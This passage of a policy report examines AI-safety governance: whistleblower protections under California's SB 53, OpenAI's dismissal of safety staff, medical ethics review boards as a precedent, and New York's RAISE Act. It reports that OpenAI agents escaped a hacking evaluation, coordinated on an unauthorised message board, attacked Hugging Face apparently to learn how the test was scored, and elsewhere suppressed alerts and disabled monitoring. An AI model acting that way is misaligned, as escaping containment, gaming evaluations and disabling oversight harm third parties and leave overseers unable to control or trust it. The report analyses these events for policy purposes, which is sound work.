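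The protection has large gaps, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several. Any employee may report a violation of the law, but only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents are protected if they report a danger that breaks no law. It is unclear how many people that covers. The danger must also be large enough to count as catastrophic under the statute, which an employee can rarely calculate. Contractors often do safety testing, but an analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators removed them from the bill's protections.

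The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as a large developer. A company has more to fear from the employee's own lawsuit. Deterring retaliation therefore depends largely on her willingness to sue a former employer in an industry where only a few companies could offer her similar work.

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, launched an online whistleblower tool. It is open to contractors, shareholders and managers as well as employees, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). They can report in any official EU language and answer the office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. Protection from retaliation was to begin on 2 August 2026,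 according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Until then, users had to rely largely on anonymity, which gives little protection when, for example, only three people have seen a document.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

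OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken the trust the work requires. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", but did not publish the details. According to press reports, the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group.

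The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and that senior staff knew about the work. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

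The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to control information, since a leak could help a thief steal a model, and an employer may have to keep personnel matters private. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in being believed. Both sides could be partly right if the three broke written rules that colleagues had routinely ignored. Korbak and colleagues say that they followed the norms of the time, and that staff can't tell what is allowed if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal.

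California's new protection, SB 53, might not have helped the researchers, even on their own account. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and METR and Redwood Research are none of these. It also covers only reports of a specific danger, while the three researchers describe most of what they did as ordinary work with outsiders.

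Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, their colleagues may conclude that speaking up is risky. Wang warned those who remained that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. If they believe her, they will say less to evaluators such as METR, who rely on staff to tell them where to look. The people most willing to speak up may also be the first to leave or lose their jobs, so a company's staff can raise fewer concerns even if no one changes their mind.

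The twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. That would be another voluntary commitment, and the company would still decide who counted as a whistleblower. The California legislature could instead add approved outside evaluators to the people employees may safely tell. Companies would reasonably worry about leaks, but evaluators already handle confidential material, and the law could require them to protect it.

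## Ethics review boards in medical research

Medical researchers once relied mainly on their own consciences to decide what was ethical, much as AI researchers do now. Today an American scientist who wants to test a drug on volunteers must first get permission from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics and safety of research on people. The US government first required such committees in 1966, so there are decades of experience with turning a professional duty into a legal one.

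### From conscience to law

Governments usually wrote rules for research on people after doctors had harmed some of them. *The Establishment of Institutional Review Boards in the U.S. Background History* (Schneider, 2005) describes an 1892 scandal over Albert Neisser, a German professor who had injected four healthy children and three adolescent prostitutes with serum from syphilis patients. None of them had consented, and all seven caught the disease. In 1900 Prussia ruled that experiments with any purpose other than diagnosing, treating or immunising the patient could be done only on competent adults who had agreed after a proper explanation. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) recounts that Germany issued national guidelines in 1931, after a tuberculosis vaccine had killed 72 infants in Lübeck. The guidelines did not stop doctors from experimenting on concentration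 camp prisoners a few years later.

The American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first was voluntary consent. The judges gave each experimenter a "personal duty" to check that consent, but they didn't make anyone responsible for overseeing the experimenters.

In 1965 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, gave a talk about unethical experiments in American medicine, and the following year he published 22 examples. He proposed that journal editors refuse to publish such work. The US Public Health Service, which paid for much medical research, had already gone further. From February 1966 it would not fund research on people unless the applicant's institution arranged for a committee of colleagues to review the subjects' rights, the method of getting consent, and the risks and benefits.

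Starting in 1932, the US Public Health Service followed 399 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. The men received free meals, medical examinations and burial insurance, but the researchers never sought their informed consent. Penicillin had proved effective by 1945, but the researchers still withheld it. The agency's 1966 ethics review policy applied to grants, and when officials reviewed the agency's own Tuskegee study in 1969, they let it continue. The study ended only after a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun, exposed it and the journalist Jean Heller reported it on 25 July 1972.

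Congress held hearings and passed the National Research Act in July 1974, by 72 votes to 14 in the Senate and 311 to 10 in the House, according to The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*. The Act required institutions to have a review board to receive research money from the federal health department. It also created a commission to identify the ethical principles behind the rules. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report named three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to limit harm and increase benefits, and justice requires them to choose subjects fairly, so that the poor do not bear the risks of research that mostly helps others.

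The health department rewrote its regulations along these lines in 1981. That December a presidential commission recommended that all federal agencies adopt the same rules, and thought 180 days would be enough. The agencies took until 1991 to agree on what became known as the Common Rule, and did not revise it until 2017.

| Step | Kind of norm | What prompted it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
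| Nuremberg Code, 1947 | Ethics, stated in a court's verdict | Experiments in Nazi camps | Each experimenter |
| Public Health Service policy, 1966 | Condition of funding | Beecher's examples | The agency, by refusing grants |
| National Research Act, 1974 | Statute | Tuskegee | The health department |
| Belmont Report, 1979 | Ethics, written at Congress's request | Tuskegee | Nobody directly |
| Common Rule, 1991 | Binding regulation | Differences between agencies' rules | The agencies that fund research |

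Scandals gave politicians a reason to regulate medical research, but doctors had already worked out much of what the politicians enacted. Beecher and other doctors already knew that patients should consent. The government added a committee that could refuse permission for a study and an agency that could withhold funding.

### How a board reviews a study

Suppose a cardiologist at a university has a federal grant to test a new blood-pressure drug on 200 patients. Before she enrols anyone, she sends the ethics review board the consent form patients will sign and a protocol explaining whom she will recruit and what she will do to them.

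A university's review board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a non-scientist and somebody with no other connection to the university. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. To review a trial of an experimental drug, a majority of the board must meet, with a non-scientist present. A single experienced member can approve some kinds of research that pose only "minimal risk", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines as no more risk than people meet in daily life or a routine examination.

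To approve the study, the board must find that the cardiologist has minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, that she will choose patients fairly and keep their data confidential, and that they will give informed consent. If her consent form leaves out a known risk of fainting, the board can make her add it. If she plans to recruit only from a homeless shelter because it is nearby, the board can require a fairer method or refuse approval. The university may still block a study that its board has approved, but it cannot authorise one that the board has refused, even if a dean wants the grant money.

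After the board approves a trial, the researcher must report unexpected harms and get permission before changing the protocol. The board reviews the trial again at least once a year and can suspend it.

Two federal agencies oversee the boards. The Office for Human Research Protections covers research that the health department funds, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers trials of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. The Office can suspend a university's "assurance", a written promise to follow the rules, without which the university cannot receive federal money for research on people. The FDA can stop a board from approving new studies or stop researchers from enrolling new patients. A university that tolerates one bad study can therefore put many others at risk.

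### Research and risks that the rules leave out

The Common Rule applies only to research that the federal government conducts, funds or chooses to regulate under it. Many universities voluntarily apply it to all their research, and Maryland and Virginia require this by law, though they do little to enforce it. Elsewhere, a company that uses its own money and tests nothing the FDA regulates may not need a review board.

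The rules also protect only "human subjects", meaning living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. A lab that trains a model on records without names may have no human subjects. In orthopaedics, for example, studies that develop algorithms on such records generally qualify for a quick review or an exemption, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

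Even when a board reviews a study, it may not weigh every kind of harm. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Suppose a researcher measures how useful a chatbot is by asking volunteers to plan the production of a pathogen with its help. The board would ask whether the volunteers had consented and whether their data were safe, but it would not be responsible for considering whether the published results might help a terrorist.

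One advantage of instructing US review boards not to consider research's effects on society is that it stops a small committee from blocking research because its members dislike the political implications. But other countries manage without this instruction. The Hastings Center's essay cites a study of 22 countries in which only the United States prohibited review bodies from considering such effects.

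### Whether review protects anyone

Nobody has measured how much harm the boards prevent. A 2011 systematic review by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady covered 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies described how boards worked and how much their decisions varied, but did not establish whether the boards protected participants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two oversight agencies had never assessed this either. There is no validated measure, and boards are only one of several protections, so when nobody is hurt in a trial, the reason may be a careful board, a careful researcher or a harmless drug.

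*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues of what boards discussed in 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions. Boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of the reviews. In half of them, boards did not compare the risks of the research with its benefits, although that comparison is one of the legal tests. Boards may have drifted towards consent forms because editing a form is easier than judging a risk, which takes knowledge and argument.

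In 2009 government investigators invented a medical device company to test the review system. They sent three commercial boards a proposal to test a surgical product on women, with a fictitious researcher and a forged medical licence, as Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. Two boards raised so many questions that the investigators gave up seeking their approval. A member of one called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board unanimously approved it as "probably very safe". That board had not checked the claim that the FDA had cleared the device, which a search of the FDA's public database would have shown to be false.

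ProPublica identified the third board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Applied Clinical Trials reported Coast's defence that the investigators had committed fraud and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. Boards have to trust applicants to some extent, but the two others had found serious problems in the same documents without detecting the fraud. The investigators had deliberately picked boards that required little paperwork, so one failure in three is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

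The investigators also set up a fictitious review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a proposal to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The health department registered the board without checking whether it existed. Officials said they did not verify such information and that the assurance process did not meaningfully protect against this kind of abuse.

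### Boards that depend on their customers

Commercial boards have since taken on a much larger share of reviews. GAO found that they reviewed 25 per cent of research on experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021, although they made up only 2 per cent of all boards. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92 per cent of the commercial boards' share, or roughly 44 per cent of the total. The figures come from data that researchers submit voluntarily, and the pandemic may have reduced universities' share in 2021.

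A researcher who dislikes a commercial board can take the next study to a competitor, so the board has a reason to be quick and agreeable. University boards have a conflict too, because the universities want the grants. Some commercial boards try to limit the problem by barring members from owning shares in the company and keeping sales staff out of meetings. According to experts GAO interviewed, commercial boards can also afford better-trained staff.

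The market for ethics review is a useful test of Hadfield's proposal for competing private regulators of AI, which relies on the government to close bad regulators. Mergers have left drug research so dependent on two review companies that closing either would be very disruptive. The government also has no measure of how well these companies protect people, so it would struggle to know when to close one.

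Inspections do little to fill the gap. Each year from 2010 to 2021, the FDA inspected about 13 per cent of the organisations that run boards. The Office for Human Research Protections completed 88 inspections in those 12 years, covering fewer than 1 per cent of its boards a year, and did not finish a routine inspection of a commercial board until 2022. The agencies choose whom to inspect partly by the number of studies a board reviews, but some of those numbers are wrong. One organisation reported the combined total for its eight boards as the figure for each of them.

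Inspectors' findings depend partly on their methods. The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4 per cent of its inspections. The other office, which examines more studies and sits in on meetings, found that boards had broken the rules in 52 per cent of its routine inspections. It restricted none of these boards, while the FDA restricted eight. A regulator that can cut off a university's funding may be reluctant to do so, because that would also stop good research.

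### The case against the boards, and the reply

Some critics think boards do too much. Zachary Schrag, a historian, argued in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials had imposed rules designed for medicine on interviews and surveys, with little evidence that social scientists were harming anyone. Carl Schneider, a law professor, argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the system does more harm than good because boards delay valuable research, decide similar cases differently and answer to almost nobody.

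A RAND study cited by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that a full ethics review took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university boards. In GAO's own small sample, two boards attached to research institutions took about 18 weeks to reach final approval, while two commercial boards took about three. If a trial led to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, and the slower review delayed that treatment by the full 15 extra weeks, nearly 300 more people would die. Few trials lead to anything so valuable, and researchers can do other preparation while they wait, but boards don't record the deaths of people waiting for a treatment.

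In the sting, three boards read the same proposal and reached opposite conclusions. Since 2020, federal rules have reduced such conflicts by requiring most studies that the health department funds at several institutions to use a single board. This saves time, but it removes the chance for a second board to catch what the first one missed.

Defenders reply that scandals like Tuskegee have become rare, which White takes as evidence that the regulations work. That is plausible, but doctors' attitudes, journals' policies and the threat of lawsuits have also changed. Particular cases are better evidence for the defence. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Research Ethics From the Inside*, the former chair of a consulting firm's review board recalls a study of people whose water supply an industrial company had contaminated. The company's lawyers had specified a design that would understate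 the damage to health and so reduce the compensation. The board insisted on a stronger design, and the client cancelled the contract.

The chair suspects that the client then found a less demanding contractor. Even a board that holds its own institution to ethical standards cannot stop a bad study if the sponsor can take it elsewhere.

Critics who find boards too strict and the investigators who found one too lax may both be right. A board that spends its time rewording consent forms can annoy careful researchers and still miss a dangerous proposal. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule exempted more low-risk research and ended annual reviews for some of the rest. This was a sensible response because it leaves boards more time for studies that could seriously hurt someone.

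### Stanford's experiment with AI research

Stanford University has tried to fill one of the gaps in the American rules. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its Ethics and Society Review, a panel that considers how AI research might harm society rather than the people taking part. Researchers who win grants from a large AI institute at the university do not receive the money until the review is complete, a means of enforcement borrowed from 1966.

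Applicants write a page or more on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they designed the project to reduce them. At first, many argued that the risks were unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific countermeasures. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then discusses the most worrying cases and asks some applicants to respond. It can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

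In one case, a team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students enrolled. The panel pointed out that such a system might learn to focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team agreed to test the system on diverse groups and to work with experts on equality in education. The panel also asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and the team promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present.

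The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response to 16, including all six large ones, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. Among the researchers with smaller grants who answered a survey, 58 per cent said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

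These results are encouraging evidence that researchers will tolerate review, but weaker evidence that it reduces harm. A third of the projects did not answer the survey, and some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Of the 16 people interviewed, only four could name a concrete change to their research. The panel also accepted some modest promises. One team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The panel approved the project after the team agreed, among other things, to explain its privacy protections in its papers.

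One strength of the scheme is that it reviews projects early, whereas AI conferences review ethics after the work is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) records that NeurIPS, a leading conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and conditionally accepted several others. Other funders ask applicants about a project's effects on society, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that their wording mostly invites descriptions of benefits.

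### What would have to change for frontier AI

Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues observe in *Governing AI-Driven Health Research* that people turn to review boards for AI because the model is familiar. Their paper covers only health research, and even there they recommend adapting the boards. One need is technical expertise. According to *Ethical use of big data for healthy communities and a strong nation*, many boards know medical privacy law but may lack members who understand data science or cybersecurity.

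For frontier AI, the greatest difficulty is that the people at risk are mostly outsiders. Patients can decline to join a trial, but the people whom a misused model might hurt have no such choice, so a board would have to decide for itself how much risk to them was acceptable. One medical researcher similarly complained that Stanford's panel had not helped to decide "whether the positives outweigh the negatives". Five or six experts can improve a project's safeguards, but nobody has authorised them to make that decision for the public.

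*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposes an AI committee modeled mainly on biosafety committees, which review work with engineered genetic material, rather than on the boards that protect human subjects. The level of review would depend on the level of risk. Biosafety committees are a better starting point than human-subjects boards because they have to consider what might escape from the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so a committee that reviewed models only before their release would have acted too late.

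Another obstacle is that frontier developers pay for their own research, so threatening to withhold grants would not work on them as it does on universities that depend on grants. The FDA's rules are a closer precedent because they cover privately funded drug trials. A company needs the agency's approval to sell a new drug, and it needs acceptable trials to get that approval. An American legislature would have to create a comparable requirement for AI models or penalize developers that skip review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make new staff positions depend on review. A developer could also make access to computing power depend on review, but its executives could cancel the arrangement whenever it became inconvenient.

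Secrecy would make a board's mistakes harder to find. Beecher took his examples from published research, which anyone with access to a medical library could read. A frontier developer can keep its most worrying experiments secret, and a board of its own employees might approve them for years, as officials did at Tuskegee. An AI board would need some members from outside the company and a duty to report serious breaches to a public authority, like INPO's duty to the nuclear regulator.

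## American laws that hold AI companies to their own safety policies

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require each large AI developer to write and publish a safety policy, and penalise it for breaking that policy. Neither law specifies how safe a model must be. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called this approach enforced self-regulation. It appeals to legislators who doubt they could write good testing rules but do not trust companies to keep promises that carry no penalty.

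In a press release on the California State Senate website, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, presented it as turning the industry's voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field". A penalty helps with the race between Alder and Birch, but each company writes its own promises, so they face equal requirements only if those promises are similar.

### What California requires

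SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts to train a model that is meant to use more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), has two tiers of duties. Every such developer must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also have a "frontier AI framework". Only these large developers face the Act's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the Act sets no penalty for a smaller developer that neglects its reporting duties.

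A framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. These include how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside assessors, the security of model weights, the response to incidents, and the risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that models get around oversight.

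The company must then follow what it has written. It has 30 days to publish and justify a material change, but the Act sets no test for a good justification, so a company could apparently just say that its competitors do less. The 30 days also seem to run from the change itself, which would let a company loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The rule still improves on the silent revisions that Zhu found, because leaving a material change unexplained is now a violation.

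A large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework, and no frontier developer may mislead anyone about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Neither rule covers reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

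*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a law under which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The checking is so far the less developed part. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, but the Act gives no official the power to enter a lab or run a test. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

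### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the size of the companies it covers and the definition of catastrophic risk, and differs mainly in how the law is administered.

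| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
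| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to add requirements | Only the legislature | The new office can add reporting and publication duties |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years |

The new office may matter more than the higher penalties. Large developers will jointly fund it, and it can ask for more information, such as what a company did after an incident, without waiting for the legislature. By contrast, California's Department of Technology will only make annual recommendations for updating the law's definitions.

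New York's disclosure statement resembles the national registry Hadfield proposed, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing one. But it has much less force, because the office has no stated power to refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, or about 0.07 per cent of revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

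### What neither law requires

SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Neither state sets a maximum level of risk, names a test that models must pass, or requires official permission to release them. A framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the company decides how much work to give them.

Suppose Alder promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model for biological risks before release, while Birch promises only to "consider external testing where appropriate". If each company then releases a model that no outsider has tested, Alder has broken the law and may owe up to $1 million, while Birch has complied even though its model may be more dangerous.

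As New York's legislators first passed it, the RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". JD Supra noted that this left the meaning of "unreasonable" to later regulation or lawsuits. Kaplow would call the prohibition a standard, and Birch would have violated it if a court had found the untested model too risky. The amendments removed the prohibition, which gave companies certainty about their duties but eliminated New York's only limit on how dangerous a model could be.

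Neither law requires an independent check that a company is following its framework. A bill in the New York State Senate would provide for outside verifiers, but developers would hire them, giving them the same conflict of interest as commercial ethics review boards. The bill would also not help with Birch, whose framework is easy to comply with.

### Keeping one policy for the law and another for the public

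A company can keep the framework that the law requires separate from its existing safety policy. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

A company that keeps its voluntary safety policy separate from its SB 53 framework can set ambitious goals in the policy without risking a penalty for missing them, but the separation makes it harder for the public to tell which promises are binding. The legal boundary between the two documents may be less firm than companies hope, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, and a voluntary safety policy also fits that definition.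 The law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

Making safety policies legally enforceable could lead companies to promise less. If a company can be penalized for breaking any specific commitment, its lawyers have good reason to change "we will" to "we aim to." Something like this may have happened under AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. But a company might be vague about its data to protect trade secrets, so this is only indirect evidence about safety promises.

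OpenAI's legal framework is broader than its voluntary one in at least one respect, because it also covers loss of control. In the legal framework, OpenAI promises to rate each new model from one to three on this and three other kinds of risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, that OpenAI then published no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It may have rated the models privately, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks.

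The Midas Project counted at least three violations by OpenAI in 2026. The maximum penalty for three would be $3 million in California and $7 million under the New York scale. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations. If each of the four missing ratings for each of three releases counted separately, the Californian maximum would be $12 million, which is still small for a company of OpenAI's size.

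An earlier dispute shows how vague wording can protect a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards against misbehaviour that its own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A court may one day have to choose between the two readings, but until then OpenAI benefits from the ambiguity in its own framework.

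To find out whether the law has weakened promises, a researcher could take every commitment in a company's voluntary policy and check whether the framework the law requires it to publish contains the same commitment, a weaker one or none. The researcher could also compare policy revisions made before and after January 2026, ideally for both developers that SB 53 covers and similar ones that it doesn't. Counting the promises weakened since that date would prove little, because companies were already loosening their policies. Anthropic, for example, widened the exception to its pause pledge almost a year before SB 53 became law.

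It also matters whether companies keep their remaining promises. If a developer replaces 40 voluntary commitments with 20 legal ones and meets all 20, the public may be better off than when the developer met only half of the 40 and nobody knew which half.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first serious test of SB 53 was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation of how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from attacking other people's computers, so that it could see their full ability.

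Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. On 21 July, OpenAI announced what had happened. It initially said the models had gone looking for the test answers. In August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

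OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California. An official at the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that it "did not meet the threshold." SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two count only if someone is killed or injured, one after a theft of model weights and the other after a loss of control. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

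The fourth kind comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It doesn't apply during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion looks narrower, since OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even without the exclusion, an official would have had to find both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

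New York copied the four definitions, so its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference. A reporting rule that applies only after people have died also misses the events that regulators could learn from with the least harm. Wiener told KQED that he still considers his law strong. He said he had to write one the governor would sign, and he doesn't consider the work finished.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outsider's security and compromise confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion. It might not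 cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems, although that could be an earlier warning of the same problem.

### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials began to investigate anyway. On 4 August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) was among those who complained that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mentions possible breaches of consumer protection and data privacy law. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

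On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

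The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company handed over blog posts, public information and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If this is accurate, it shows another weakness in a system that relies on companies to report on themselves, because the state can demand more but may have to go to court to get it.

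OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for detecting agents that depart from their instructions. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports both sides. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's own disclosure, which supports OpenAI's first point. But those disclosures do little to answer the charge of deception, because a company can face the same hazard as its rivals and still misdescribe its precautions. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

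Bonta's lawyers cite two laws in the caption of the complaint. One is California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows officials to stop a public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger that affects a considerable number of people. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, but the complaint could still rely on it, because a claim of unlawful business practice can rest on the breach of another statute.

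There are good reasons to prefer the older laws to SB 53. The intrusion did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, and a company that breaks its framework faces only a small civil penalty under the Act. Bonta wants a judge to use the older laws to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from practices he considers risky. If he wins, a court could in effect set safety requirements for one company, which SB 53 does not allow any official to do.

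### How older laws make assurances enforceable

A developer might state on its website that it tests dangerous models only in sealed environments, under constant human supervision. No statute requires these precautions, but if the company leaves the models unsupervised at weekends, the statement is misleading, and a state can sue because customers and the public are likely to rely on it. The company breaks the law by misdescribing its precautions, even if the precautions it takes are adequate.

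Deception law therefore covers voluntary policies as well as legally required frameworks, so keeping the two in separate documents gives a company only limited protection. But, like SB 53, it lets a company avoid liability by saying less. Public nuisance law doesn't depend on promises, so a judge can order a developer to stop endangering the public even if it has never published a safety policy. That danger is hard to prove because the known victims are particular organisations, and Bonta has to show a threat to the public at large. He argues that any system connected to the internet could be at risk from the next loss of control.

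The suit also illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry that companies that look for dangers supply evidence to people who sue them. Bonta uses OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that it should have foreseen this one. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He would have had less to quote if the company had studied and published less. This is an argument for making disclosure compulsory, so that frank companies are not the only ones facing this legal risk.

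Other states are using old laws in much the same way. At least eight had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's deceptive practices law and on public nuisance law. He also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it is now applying it to AI safety. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar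 demands. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

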